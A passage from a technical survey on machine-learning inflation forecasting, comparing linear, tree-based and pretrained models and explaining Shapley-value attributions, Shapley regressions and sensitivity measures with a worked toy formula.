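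Results for single-country versions are similarly mixed. *Density forecasts of inflation* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2024) compared a forest built on French data with forecasts from Insee, the national statistics institute. The forest was better at short horizons than at long ones and slow to react to sharp changes. It could not match Insee's estimates for the current month, which draw on judgement and early price data.

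*AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026), from the Czech National Bank, reports gains over conventional linear models. Its forecast combines different parts of the distribution predicted by a forest of decision trees, using weights that change over time. This forecast also beats the forest's own mean and median, so some of the gain over linear models probably comes from the weighting rather than the trees.

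Agyekum's Canadian results look much more favourable to tree-based models. ARIMA was significantly better than every machine-learning model one month ahead, but XGBoost's RMSE was 27% lower than ARIMA's at six months and 72% lower at 12. I would not rely on the 72%. The test runs from September 2020 to April 2026, so it covers only one surge in inflation and one decline. XGBoost's error was also smaller at 12 months than at three, which is unusual and needs an explanation. At three months, ARIMA has the lower RMSE but the Diebold–Mariano test favours XGBoost, which cannot happen if both measures use squared errors from the same forecasts.

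### Pretrained time-series models

Researchers have compared simple and complex forecasts for decades. In 2000, a simple statistical method called Theta won M3, one of the public M forecasting competitions. A method based on a neural network won the next, M4, which covered 100,000 time series. In 2020, gradient boosting dominated M5, which used Walmart sales data. Those models had to learn from the competition's own data. Recent work tests pretrained models, which are large neural networks that have already learned from huge collections of time series and can forecast a new one without further fitting.

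Pretrained forecasting models now do very well on broad benchmarks. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's pretrained model on 100 tasks from retail, energy, economics and other fields. They measured each model's average improvement over a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle. Chronos-2's improvement was 11.8 percentage points larger than that of the best model trained separately for each task.

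Chronos-2 has a smaller lead in economics. The same authors used it to forecast 110 components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. When it forecast each component alone, it was about as accurate as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. When it forecast related products together, such as all foods, it was significantly more accurate three and 12 months ahead. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) likewise finds that gains over classical methods "are not automatic" and depend on using related series. A fair comparison should therefore give the linear model the related series too. The comparison could also use an average of several simple methods, which *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) describes as the standard for judging competition entries.

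Pretraining can also undermine the replay of history, because a model that learned from data up to 2024 may already have seen the outcomes it is supposed to forecast for 2015. To avoid this, Carriero and colleagues first trained MACROCAST, a small network, on artificial series only. At each forecast date, they then adjusted it using simulated data based on the vintage available that day. They compared it with other models on 123 US series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table shows the median ratio of each model's RMSE to that of an autoregression with a single lag.

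| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression (linear) | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |
| Factor model (linear) | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

For a typical series, the best network improved on a one-lag autoregression by 3% at one month and by 0.5% at 12 months. The factor model was nearly as good at one month. Gains were far larger for a few series. MACROCAST cut the error for US payroll employment by 25% at one month and 10% at 12 months, and Chronos-2 cut the median error for housing series by 24% at 12 months.

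Most of MACROCAST's advantage came around the 2001 recession and the 2008–2009 crisis. The autoregression was hard to beat in calm expansions, and it forecast the US policy rate better when the Federal Reserve raised rates steadily in 2022 and 2023. In the euro area, by contrast, the linear models did better around the financial crisis and the forest did better in the quiet decade that followed. Complex models are therefore not always more accurate in turbulent times, and each institution has to check its own model on its own series.

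### What a linear model offers besides accuracy

When accuracy is similar, a linear model has advantages over a complex model explained by attributions. Its coefficients are the same for every forecast, so a central bank can quote the same effect of wage growth at every meeting. An attribution may give wage growth a different share of the forecast next month even if wage growth has not changed.

A coefficient also comes with a standard error. If the coefficient on wage growth is 0.3 and its standard error is 0.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, and the analyst can reject the hypothesis that wage growth has no predictive value. Attribution methods do not usually produce such a test. An analyst can refit a forest on resampled data to see how much the attributions vary, but this does not test a fixed effect.

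Linear models can still mislead, especially when inputs are correlated. A correlation of 0.95 between two inputs multiplies the standard errors of their coefficients by 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2. The interval for the wage growth coefficient would then run from about −0.3 to 0.9. An analyst who reads the coefficient without the interval could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Lags also make a linear model harder to interpret. Each equation in Agyekum's 11-lag model has 22 lag coefficients, and neighbouring lags of inflation are highly correlated, so individual coefficients mean little. Penalties such as ridge improve the forecast, but they shrink the coefficients towards zero by design, and the ordinary standard errors no longer apply.

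The most accurate linear model may also be hard to read. Lenza and colleagues' average of 500 models reduces to a single weighted sum, but that sum has 122 weights, two for the lags of inflation and two for those of each of 60 indicators. An institution should therefore compare its black-box model with both the most accurate linear model and the one that staff would actually present. The first comparison shows how much accuracy non-linearity adds, and the second shows how much accuracy staff give up by keeping the model readable.

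A linear model also leaves out interactions. Suppose the toy formula, 2 + 0.5w + 0.2e + 0.1we, describes inflation correctly, and an analyst fits a linear regression to calm years in which w and e are unrelated and average zero. The regression will give 2 + 0.5w + 0.2e. At w = 2 and e = 3, it forecasts 3.6% instead of 4.2%. The analyst would report that an extra point of wage growth adds 0.5 points to inflation, perhaps with a small standard error, when at current energy prices it adds 0.8. The standard error measures only sampling noise, so it can be small even when the equation has the wrong form.

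### Interpretable models or explained black boxes

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, a Bank of England working paper (Buckmann and Potjagailo, 2025), quotes the central step of her argument, that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users cannot tell where. Rudin also called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data arranged in tables with meaningful columns, the kind most economic forecasters use.

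The first part of the argument is too strong for some uses, because an explanation of one forecast can be correct without reproducing the whole model. For example, "The forecast would have been 0.6 points lower with normal energy prices" can be exactly true of a forest with 50,000 rules. But the argument applies when someone generalises from explanations of single forecasts to how the model behaves elsewhere. Central banks often want to do this, since they need a general account of inflation as well as the reasons for one month's number.

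Whether an interpretable model can match the accuracy of a complex one depends on the data. Buckmann and Potjagailo cite machine-learning studies in which interpretable models that ignore interactions often do worse than forests and gradient boosting. They regard the question as open for economic forecasting, where samples are short and a restricted model may avoid fitting chance patterns. Economic indicators also overlap so much that a model using only a few of them often forecasts worse than one using many, and the choice of those few is unstable.

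Explaining a black box after it is built leaves its forecast unchanged and can expose spurious patterns, which a developer can then remove. It can also show that a simpler model would do. Lenza and colleagues found that most of the main inputs to their forest had a roughly linear relationship with inflation, with households' price expectations the clear exception. A forecaster could take that as a reason to try a linear model with one curved term.

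People also have to read the explanations correctly. Buckmann and Potjagailo cite a 2020 study in which data scientists often misunderstood Shapley values and used interpretable additive models more accurately. Rudin's case for interpretable models is therefore strongest where they forecast about as well as complex ones, and an institution can build an interpretable model to find out.

### Additive models with economic structure

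An additive model lets each input have a curved effect but adds the effects together:

forecast = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>k</sub>)

A linear regression is the special case of an additive model in which every f is a straight line. The analyst can plot each function and see the input's full effect at every value, without a separate explanation method. However, an additive model cannot represent interactions between inputs. It could not reproduce the 0.1we term in the toy formula, so it would make the same 0.6-point error as the linear regression.

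Buckmann and Potjagailo discuss a compromise in which the modeller sorts inputs into blocks, such as expectations, economic activity and energy prices. Inputs can interact within a block but not across blocks. If wages and energy prices shared a "costs" block, the model could learn the toy formula exactly and show that costs contributed 2.2 points to the 4.2% forecast. To find out how much of the 2.2 points came from wages, the analyst would still need an attribution, though of a much smaller model.

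Economists have built such models from both neural networks and trees. Goulet Coulombe's *Neural Phillips Curve* gives each block of US inflation drivers its own network and adds the outputs. Buckmann and Potjagailo report that it beat all its benchmarks after 2020, including a random forest. In a study of US Treasury bonds, Bianchi, Büchner and Tamoni found that a network with separate blocks forecast returns at least as well as one in which all inputs could interact. The useful non-linearity in that case lay within the blocks, so separating them did not make the forecasts worse.

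The Bank of England's own model of UK inflation uses boosted trees, with up to 200 in each of five blocks. One block covers the trend in inflation, and the other four cover domestic demand, domestic supply, global demand and global supply. The model uses monotonicity constraints, which set the direction of an input's effect. Under a positive constraint, raising the input while holding the others constant cannot lower the forecast.

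The constraints let the model use the same data in two ways. Low unemployment can accompany high inflation when demand is strong, or low inflation when supply is plentiful. Trees in the demand block can only make splits in which lower unemployment goes with higher inflation, and trees in the supply block can only make splits in which it goes with lower inflation. In tests on later data, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of a random forest and an unrestricted boosted model.

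Buckmann and Potjagailo take this as evidence that imposing structure need not reduce accuracy. It also means that we cannot use accuracy to tell which structure is right. Without the constraints, the activity block no longer showed plausible cycles in demand, and supply appeared less important. The division between demand and supply therefore depends partly on the signs the economists imposed. Those signs may well be correct, but a bank that presents the result to the public should say they are assumptions. Buckmann and Potjagailo describe the model as predictive and do not claim that it fully identifies causes.

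Constraints can also remove real effects. In the toy formula, an extra point of wage growth changes inflation by 0.5 + 0.1e, which is negative when e is below −5. A model with a positive constraint on wages could not learn this negative effect. With few observations in that region, the constraint would probably still help the forecast by stopping the model from fitting noise.

### How large a gain justifies the extra work

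Where errors have a price, the rule is to choose the complex model if

g × L > V

where L is the yearly cost of forecast errors under the best linear model, g is the share of that cost that the complex model removes, and V is the extra yearly cost of validating, explaining and monitoring it. Because test results are uncertain, g should be a cautious figure, such as the lower end of its 95% interval, rather than the average.

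The grocer loses €1 on each unsold unit and €3 on each missed sale. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 units, even the best order costs an average of about €25.40 in waste and missed sales. For 1,000 products ordered weekly, the annual loss L is about €1.32 million. If the extra validation costs €40,000 a year, the complex model has to reduce the error by at least 3% to cover it. A shop with 50 such products would need a reduction of about 60%, so it should keep the linear model.

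A central bank cannot easily put a monetary value on its forecast errors, so it needs a threshold for adopting the complex model. A reasonable threshold is an RMSE at least 5% below that of the strongest linear benchmark, on real-time data and at the horizon that matters for the decision. Smaller gaps can come from rounding or from the choice of benchmark. The complex model's RMSE should also be no more than 10% above the benchmark's in either calm or turbulent periods. Both numbers are judgements, and a bank could defend others if it set them before seeing the results. If the sample is too short to distinguish a 5% gain from chance, the bank can run both models side by side and base decisions on the linear one until it has more outcomes to compare.

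An interpretable model that comes within the same 5% should be chosen over the black box. For UK inflation, this rule would favour the Bank of England's block model over a random forest. Linear models did better on euro area headline inflation, so the forest would not qualify as the main model there, but it could still serve as a cross-check. MACROCAST's 25% gain on US payrolls is well above the accuracy threshold, though the bank would still need to check how it performs in calm years.

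## Attributing a forecast to its inputs

A central bank that adopts a black-box model still has to explain each forecast. People usually ask for a breakdown, such as how much of the rise in forecast inflation comes from wages and how much from energy. With a linear regression, an analyst can calculate this by multiplying each coefficient by the difference between the input and its reference value. This method does not work for a formula such as 2 + 0.5w + 0.2e + 0.1we, where w stands for wages and e for energy. At w = 2 and e = 3, the last term adds 0.6 points to the forecast, and this amount comes from wages and energy jointly.

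### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. For a forecast, the inputs are the members and the change in the forecast is the winnings. The analyst starts from the reference input, moves the inputs to their current values one at a time, and records how much each move changes the forecast. These changes depend on the order of the moves, so the analyst averages each input's change over all possible orders.

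In the toy example, the forecast is 2% at the reference input (w = 0, e = 0) and 4.2% now, which leaves 2.2 points to divide between wages and energy. If wages change first, the forecast rises to 3%, and the change in energy then raises it to 4.2%. If energy changes first, the forecast rises to 2.6%, and the change in wages then raises it to 4.2%.

| Order | Wages add | Energy adds |
|---|---|---|
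| Wages first | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Energy first | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Wages get the 1.0 points they add alone plus half of the joint 0.6. Energy gets its own 0.6 points plus the other half.

For n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of inputs that does not include j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the forecast when the inputs in S have their current values and the others do not. The first bracket is the weight on S, which is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before j in a random order. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when j is added to S. With two inputs, both possible sets have a weight of one half, as in the table.

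The shares add up to the full change in the forecast. An input that never changes the forecast gets zero, and two inputs that play the same role get equal shares. Shapley proved that only this division has these properties and also meets a condition on how the values of separate games add together. His proof concerns how to divide a total, and later theorems limit what a user can infer from the shares.

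The choice of reference input can change the ranking. Suppose last quarter's inputs were w = 1 and e = 1, which gave a forecast of 2.8%. Measured from that reference, the rise is 1.4 points. Whichever input moves first adds 0.6 points and the other adds 0.8, so each gets 0.7 on average. Wages contributed more than energy to the gap from normal conditions, but the two contributed equally to the rise since last quarter. A bank explaining a revision since its last meeting should use that meeting's inputs as the reference. It should also use the same model for both forecasts, because otherwise part of the revision comes from refitting the model rather than from the data.

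### Breaking or keeping correlations

To compute v(S), the analyst has to decide how to handle the inputs outside S. One option is to replace them with fixed reference values or values from randomly chosen past dates, regardless of the values of the inputs in S. This breaks the correlations among the inputs. The other option is to average the forecast over past cases in which the inputs in S were close to their current values, which keeps the correlations.

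The difference is largest when inputs move together. Suppose energy prices have always been exactly 1.5 times excess wage growth. Anyone who learns that w = 2 then also knows that e = 3, so the forecast goes straight to 4.2%. With the reference forecast held at 2%, whichever input comes first gets all 2.2 points and the other gets none. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1.1 points.

The coefficients have no effect on this even split. If the toy formula were 2 + 1.1w, which omits energy and also gives 4.2% at w = 2, the version that keeps correlations would still attribute 1.1 points to energy. The version that breaks them would attribute 2.2 points to wages and none to energy.

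An analyst who wants to know which inputs the model's calculation relies on should therefore break the correlations between inputs, for example when checking whether the model uses an indicator it should not. Keeping the correlations is better for finding out how much knowing each input's value helps predict the forecast, for example when deciding which data releases to watch. Neither method shows how a policy that changed wages would affect inflation.

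Breaking correlations also has a drawback, because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never have occurred. In the example, the data contain no case with high wage growth and normal energy prices. A neural network could match the toy formula on every past case and still forecast 5% instead of 3% at w = 2 and e = 0. The attribution would then be 2.3 points for wages and −0.1 for energy, based partly on a forecast that nobody has been able to check.

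*Mixing it up* (Schröder, 2025), a study of US inflation risks, breaks the correlations between inputs to describe how the model produces its forecast. In the paper's simulations, a version that kept the correlations led to similar qualitative conclusions, but this may not hold when the correlations are stronger.

Readers cannot tell from the label "SHAP" alone which version an analyst used, because papers disagree about which one is standard. García-García and colleagues describe standard SHAP as preserving correlations between inputs, whereas *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) uses "standard" for the version that breaks them.

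### Computing attributions

The exact formula requires a forecast for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets, 20 have about a million, and 122 have about 5 × 10³⁶. With more than about 20 inputs, analysts have to approximate, use the structure of the model, or group the inputs.

The simplest approximation is to sample some of the orders. Zhao and colleagues do this for a model that forecasts temperature from 14 weather variables over 24 hours, or 336 input values. They start with every input at its average, restore the actual values one at a time in random order, and record how much the forecast changes at each step. The shares add up exactly to the total change in the forecast for any number of sampled orders, but each share has a sampling error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. They also run each order in reverse. If inputs interact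 only in pairs, as in the toy formula, averaging the results from one order and its reverse gives the exact shares.

KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the forecast based on which inputs have their current values. In the toy example, wages alone add 1.0, energy alone adds 0.6, and together they add 2.2. The method finds the two numbers closest to 1.0 and 0.6 that sum to 2.2. Raising both by 0.3 gives 1.3 and 0.9, the exact Shapley values. With many inputs, the result depends on which subsets the program draws.

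TreeSHAP works only on tree ensembles and uses their branches to avoid listing subsets. When a tree splits on an input outside S, the usual version of the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training cases went each way. Suppose a tree splits first on whether wage growth is high and, if it is, then on whether energy prices are high. Of the 40 training quarters with high wage growth, 10 had low energy prices and a forecast of 3%, and 30 had high energy prices and a forecast of 4.2%. If only wage growth is known, and it is high, the tree's forecast is 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 4.2% = 3.9%.

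The 75% is the share among quarters with high wage growth, so this procedure keeps part of the correlation between the inputs. Another version of TreeSHAP fills in the missing inputs from a set of reference cases, which breaks the correlation. The two versions can give different attributions for the same forest, though each is exact for the v(S) it uses.

Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from their reference values to their current values. For each input, it averages the local sensitivity along the way and multiplies by the change in that input. In the toy formula, the sensitivity to wages is 0.5 + 0.1e, which rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as e goes from 0 to 3. The average is 0.65, and multiplying by the change of 2 in wages gives 1.3. The same calculation gives 0.9 for energy.

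Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions here because the only interaction is a simple product. If the last term were 0.1w²e, it would add 1.2 points to the forecast. Shapley values would attribute 0.6 points to each input, but integrated gradients would attribute 0.8 to wages and 0.4 to energy. In Schröder's simulations, Shapley methods broke down whole density forecasts more accurately than integrated gradients did. Integrated gradients is also unsuitable for tree ensembles, because their local sensitivity is zero except where the prediction jumps.

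The costs differ widely. In the table, n is the number of inputs, and a run means computing one forecast.

| Method | Models it suits | Main cost of explaining one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Any | 2ⁿ runs for each reference case |
| Sampled orders | Any | n + 1 runs for each order |
| KernelSHAP | Any | One run for each sampled subset and reference case |
| TreeSHAP (usual version) | Tree ensembles | Grows with trees × final groups × depth² |
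| Integrated gradients | Neural networks | Typically 20 to 300 gradient calculations |

For the weather model, 32 orders and their reverses take about 21,600 runs, while KernelSHAP with 2,000 subsets and 100 reference cases takes 200,000 runs. For a forest of 500 trees with 100 final groups and a depth of 10, TreeSHAP needs a few million elementary steps, which take a computer less than about a second. Computing time therefore rarely prevents a bank from explaining a forest, but it may limit how often the bank can explain a large neural network with a method that works on any model.

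### Grouping lags and related indicators

Attributions to neighbouring lags of a variable are as hard to interpret as their coefficients in a linear regression. An attribution may assign 0.9 points to this month's wage growth and −0.7 to last month's, when a policymaker needs the total of 0.2. García-García and colleagues describe Vector SHAP, which treats all the lags of a variable as one input. This also saves computing time. Ten variables with 12 lags each make 120 inputs, which have 2^120 subsets. Grouping the lags by variable leaves ten inputs with 1,024 subsets, few enough to calculate the attributions exactly.

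*Deep-π\** (Montes-Galdón, 2026) also groups related indicators. The model estimates US trend inflation, the persistent part of inflation, from 122 monthly indicators. Montes-Galdón, an economist at the European Central Bank, sorts them into nine groups, such as employment, housing, and money and credit. He computes exact Shapley values by running the network on all 512 subsets of the groups, setting the indicators outside each subset to their medians.

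He uses two networks. One reads each month's indicators separately, and the other averages them over recent months, with more weight on months that resemble the current one. When a group is outside the subset, he sets its past values to their medians too, because the group's history would otherwise still affect the result.

The table breaks down, for each network, the rise in the forward-looking trend from January 2019 to its peak in March 2021, in percentage points. The forward-looking trend is the version of the trend that best predicts inflation over the next year.

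| Group | Network without past months | Network with past months |
|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Money and credit | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| All other groups | −0.16 | 0.05 |
| Total rise | 4.91 | 5.56 |

The totals include a small change that no group accounts for. In the first network, a recovering economy and labour market explain most of the rise, while in the second, the surge in money and credit in 2020 explains half of it. Neither network forecast significantly better than the other after the pandemic, and Montes-Galdón treats the disagreement as uncertainty about the model. Computing Shapley values exactly removes the approximation error in explaining a single network, but it cannot show which network is right.

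Data from past months account for much of the difference. When Montes-Galdón limited the second network's money and credit data to the current month, that group's contribution fell from 2.78 to 1.31 points. Changing the reference input from medians to average values in 2010–2019 had a smaller effect, altering no contribution to the rise of the trends by more than 0.52 points. A change of that size would still matter for a group that contributes only 0.66 points.

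Analysts can calculate a share for every input and add up the shares within each group, but the total may differ from the share calculated for the group as a whole. Suppose a tree adds 0.6 points only when this month's wage growth, last month's wage growth and energy prices are all high. If the three inputs are treated separately, each gets 0.2, so wages get 0.4 in total, but if the two wage inputs are grouped, wages and energy get 0.3 each. For a statement about wages as a whole, I would group them, because their share then does not depend on how many lags the developer included.

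Grouping lags hides which one mattered. Zhao and colleagues instead give each lag its own share of the attribution, which helps in deciding how much history a model needs.

### Attributing accuracy

An input can have a large effect on a forecast without making it more accurate. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, measures an input's effect on accuracy. The analyst shuffles one input's past values among the dates, runs the model again, and records how much the error grows. The result is one number per input for the whole test period, so it does not show whether the input raised or lowered any particular forecast.

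Permutation importance can understate inputs that duplicate each other. Suppose a model uses the average of two identical surveys. Shuffling one survey distorts the average half as much as shuffling both together, so the squared error grows by only a quarter as much. An analyst who tested the surveys one at a time might drop both, even though the model needs the information they share. Shuffling also breaks the link between an input and its own past, which can produce unrealistic economic histories.

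Shapley values can also divide a forecast's error among its inputs, if v(S) measures the error instead of the forecast. If inflation turns out to be 3%, the toy forecast of 4.2% has a squared error of 1.44, compared with 1 for the reference forecast of 2%, so using the inputs increased the squared error by 0.44. Wages account for 0.14 of this increase and energy for 0.30, even though wages had the larger share of the forecast.

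Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* to find out which details of individual UK prices help forecast inflation. They combined a gradient-boosting forecast based on these prices with two others, one based on macroeconomic data and one on past inflation. From 2020 to 2024, adding the price data reduced the average absolute error by 2.91%. They then divided the price data into five groups, retrained the boosting model on each of the 31 non-empty combinations, and calculated each group's share of the gain.

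| Group | Share of the 2.91% gain |
|---|---|
| Calendar-month indicators | 1.04 |
| Largest price changes (top three deciles) | 0.77 |
| Average and middle price changes | 0.68 |
| Lowest price changes (bottom three deciles) | 0.53 |
| Share of prices that did not change | −0.12 |

These figures do not explain why the inflation forecast was high in any one month. A group of inputs could have pushed the forecast up in one month and down in the next, and improved it both times. A model retrained without a group can also make up for some of the loss by using the other groups, which a fixed model cannot do. The shares therefore help a statistics office decide which data are worth collecting, but they do not help a central banker explain this month's forecast.

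The gain is small, and before 2020 the price data made the combined forecast slightly worse on average. The shares would be hard to use as a guide for a calm period.

### Attributing uncertainty

An attribution of the point forecast does not explain why the range around it is wide. Suppose the toy forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 points when energy prices are normal and 1.1 when e = 3, regardless of wages. The 90% interval is then 3.6 points wide instead of 1.6. Energy accounts for all of the extra width, although wages contributed more to the point forecast. A bank that wants to narrow the range should look for better information on energy.

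Schröder's method covers the whole density forecast. He divides the possible values of inflation into narrow bins and attributes the probability in each bin separately, relative to the average of the model's past density forecasts. For each input, he draws a random past date and a random order of the inputs, and measures how the bin's probability changes when the input takes its current value. He repeats this 1,000 times for each decomposition. The shares add up only approximately because the draws do not cover every combination, but he found the gap small.

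One of his examples is a forecast made in early 2021 for US core inflation a year later. The density had two peaks, a small one near the 2% target and a larger one close to the inflation rate that followed. Commodity prices contributed most to the second peak, followed by past inflation. An attribution of the average forecast would have shown that commodity prices raised it, but not that they had created a separate high-inflation scenario. A second model, based on quantile regression, produced a density with a single peak near 2%, and commodity prices contributed less to it.

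The same approach works for any measure calculated from the density, so an analyst could apply it to the width of an interval. Schröder applies it to measures of risk. One weights every inflation outcome above 2% by its squared distance from 2%, so an input that raises the probability of 8% inflation counts for much more than one that raises the probability of 3% inflation. The attribution then depends on the policymaker's preferences as well as the model. For a policymaker who cares only about inflation being too low, an input that affects only the upper tail would get no share.

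The choice of reference period matters here too. Schröder's data go back to the 1970s, when inflation risks were very high. Measured against the average over the full dataset, the inputs' contributions in a calm year add up to a large negative number even if nothing unusual is happening. Schröder suggests using a period of stable inflation as the reference instead.

### Testing contributions with a Shapley regression

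To give attributions the standard errors they lack, Joseph (2019), in *Shapley regressions*, developed a method at the Bank of England that treats the Shapley values as inputs to a second regression. The analyst calculates each input's Shapley value for every date in a test sample, then regresses the actual outcomes on those values. For the toy model this is

inflation<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>w</sub>φ<sub>w,t</sub> + β<sub>e</sub>φ<sub>e,t</sub> + error<sub>t</sub>

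A coefficient near 1 means that when wages contribute one more point to the forecast, inflation is on average about a point higher, holding energy's contribution fixed. A coefficient of zero or less means that the contribution has no useful link to the outcome, and the test checks whether the data rule this out. Suppose the coefficient is 0.9 for wages and 0.2 for energy, both with a standard error of 0.3. The evidence supports the model's use of wages, but its use of energy could reflect a chance pattern in the training data.

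Analysts can present the results in a standard regression table, which Joseph thinks makes machine learning easier to use in decisions. *From interpretability to inference*, the 2024 version of the paper, describes linear regression as a special case. In a linear model, each Shapley value is the coefficient times the input's difference from its average, so the second regression gives coefficients of exactly 1 on the training data.

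In *Wir sind die Roboter*, a Bank of England study of financial crises, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues trained models on 140 years of data from 17 countries. Shapley values showed that the main predictors were credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates). The data contain almost 50 crises, few enough for a flexible model to find patterns that occurred by chance. A Shapley regression is valuable here because it can check whether the contributions of credit growth are associated with crises in data that the model has not seen.

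As in any regression, correlation between the contributions inflates the standard errors. The theory behind the test also relies on large samples, but a central bank with ten years of quarterly forecasts has only 40 observations. Because the test covers the whole sample, it cannot confirm the attribution of a single forecast.

### Explaining a forecast by past episodes

All of these methods become harder to read as the number of inputs grows. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, divide a forecast among past dates instead. For many models, a forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes:

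forecast = a<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>N</sub>y<sub>N</sub>

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the outcome at past date i, and the weight a<sub>i</sub> reflects how similar that date is to the present, according to the model. In a 2026 presentation of the method, the data contain 1,732 inputs, including lags and moving averages, but only 252 quarters. A chart of weights over time is much easier to read than a chart of 1,732 attributions, and economists already know what happened in most of those quarters.

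The weights are easy to see in a random forest, because each tree's forecast is an average of past outcomes. Suppose a forest has two trees. The first groups the current quarter with quarters A and B, and the second groups it with B and C. B gets a weight of 0.5, and A and C get 0.25 each. If inflation was 10% in A, 12% in B and 4% in C, the forecast is 9.5%.

The last layer of a neural network is usually a linear regression on the outputs of the layer before it, so the weights on past quarters can be calculated from that regression. Some weights can be negative, which means that the network treats those quarters as the opposite of the present one.

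Their inflation forecasts for the third quarter of 2020 show how analysts can use the weights. Inflation was 4.5% at an annual rate, but every model forecast less, some as low as −5%. The models had put heavy weight on the financial crisis, particularly the end of 2008, when oil prices had also collapsed. Some had also given negative weights to the high inflation of the late 1970s, which lowered the forecasts further. An economist who saw those weights could have argued that a pandemic was a poor match for either period. Removing those weights brought the forecasts much closer to the outcome.

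The weights also help explain why models disagree. For the first quarter of 2021, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared boosted trees with the network from Goulet Coulombe's *Neural Phillips Curve*, which builds on the relationship between inflation and economic slack. The boosted trees relied mostly on the previous 30 years of low inflation and forecast inflation only slightly above 2%. The network gave its largest weight to the second quarter of 1979, at the start of the second oil crisis, and correctly pointed to a surge.

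A convincing analogy explains where a forecast came from, but the forecast's accuracy still has to be tested. The network had the better analogy, but whether it was more accurate than the boosted trees depends on whether 2020 is included. From 2021 to early 2024, the network's RMSE was 10% lower than that of an autoregression with four lags, and the boosted trees' was 1% lower. With 2020 included, the network's RMSE was 36% higher than the autoregression's, and the boosted trees' was 20% lower. Several of the paper's models also drew on earlier periods of rising interest rates to predict a sharp contraction in 2022 that did not happen.

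The weights do not show which inputs made two periods look alike, so an economist who wants to know whether the resemblance to 1979 came from oil prices or wages still needs an attribution to inputs. The weights also have no confidence bands, which the paper lists as future work.

### What an attribution report should state

A chart of contributions should come with enough information for another analyst to reproduce it, including the method and its version, such as which form of TreeSHAP. If the method uses sampling, the report should give the number of samples and how much the contributions vary between runs. It should also state whether the contributions are to a forecast, an error or a measure of risk.

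The report should give the reference input and the forecast at that input, so readers know what total the shares add up to. It should list the inputs in each group, with their lags, and say whether staff grouped them before the calculation or added up individual shares afterwards. It should also say whether the method keeps or breaks the correlations between inputs, and name any inputs so closely correlated that this choice changes their ranking.

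For the toy forecast, a note under the chart could read:

A model forecasts inflation of 4.2% from two inputs, wage growth and energy prices, with no lags. With both inputs at normal levels, which serve as the reference input, the forecast is 2%. Exact Shapley values attribute 1.3 percentage points of the 2.2-point difference to wage growth and 0.9 to energy prices. The calculation treats the inputs separately rather than as a group, and it breaks any correlation between them by varying each independently of the other.

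## Measuring how a forecast responds when an input changes

A policymaker may also want to know how much the forecast would change if wage growth were one point higher. That depends on local sensitivity, the slope of the forecast at the current inputs. In the toy formula, 2 + 0.5w + 0.2e + 0.1we, the slope for wages is 0.5 + 0.1e, so it rises from 0.5 in normal conditions (w = 0, e = 0) to 0.8 at the current inputs (w = 2, e = 3). The slope for energy is 0.2 + 0.1w, so it rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

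An attribution does not give these slopes. The Shapley value for wages is 1.3 points when excess wage growth is 2 points. That is 0.65 per point, which lies between the slope in normal conditions and the current slope. If excess wage growth rises from 2 to 3 points, the forecast rises from 4.2% to 5.0%, but an analyst who used 0.65 would expect 4.85%. A different reference input would also change the attribution per point, but not the current slope.

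### Finite differences and the size of the step

With a real black-box model, an analyst can measure sensitivity by running the model twice and subtracting. The result is a finite difference. The forward version for wages is

change = forecast(w + h, e) − forecast(w, e)

where h is the step. Dividing the change by h gives a slope. A central difference runs the model at w + h and w − h and divides by 2h, which usually gets closer to the slope at w itself.

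Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend reporting the forward change instead of a slope. The forward change is exactly how much the model's prediction changes when an input changes by a stated amount. People tend to read a slope as the effect of a one-unit increase, which is wrong if the model curves. In one of the paper's illustrations, this error is almost as large as the true change.

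The choice of step matters more for tree ensembles, because their forecasts move in jumps and the slope is zero almost everywhere. Suppose that, at current energy prices, a forest forecasts 4.1% when w is between 1.9 and 2.3, and 4.5% when w is between 2.3 and 3.1.

| Starting value of w | Step | Change in forecast | Change per point of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
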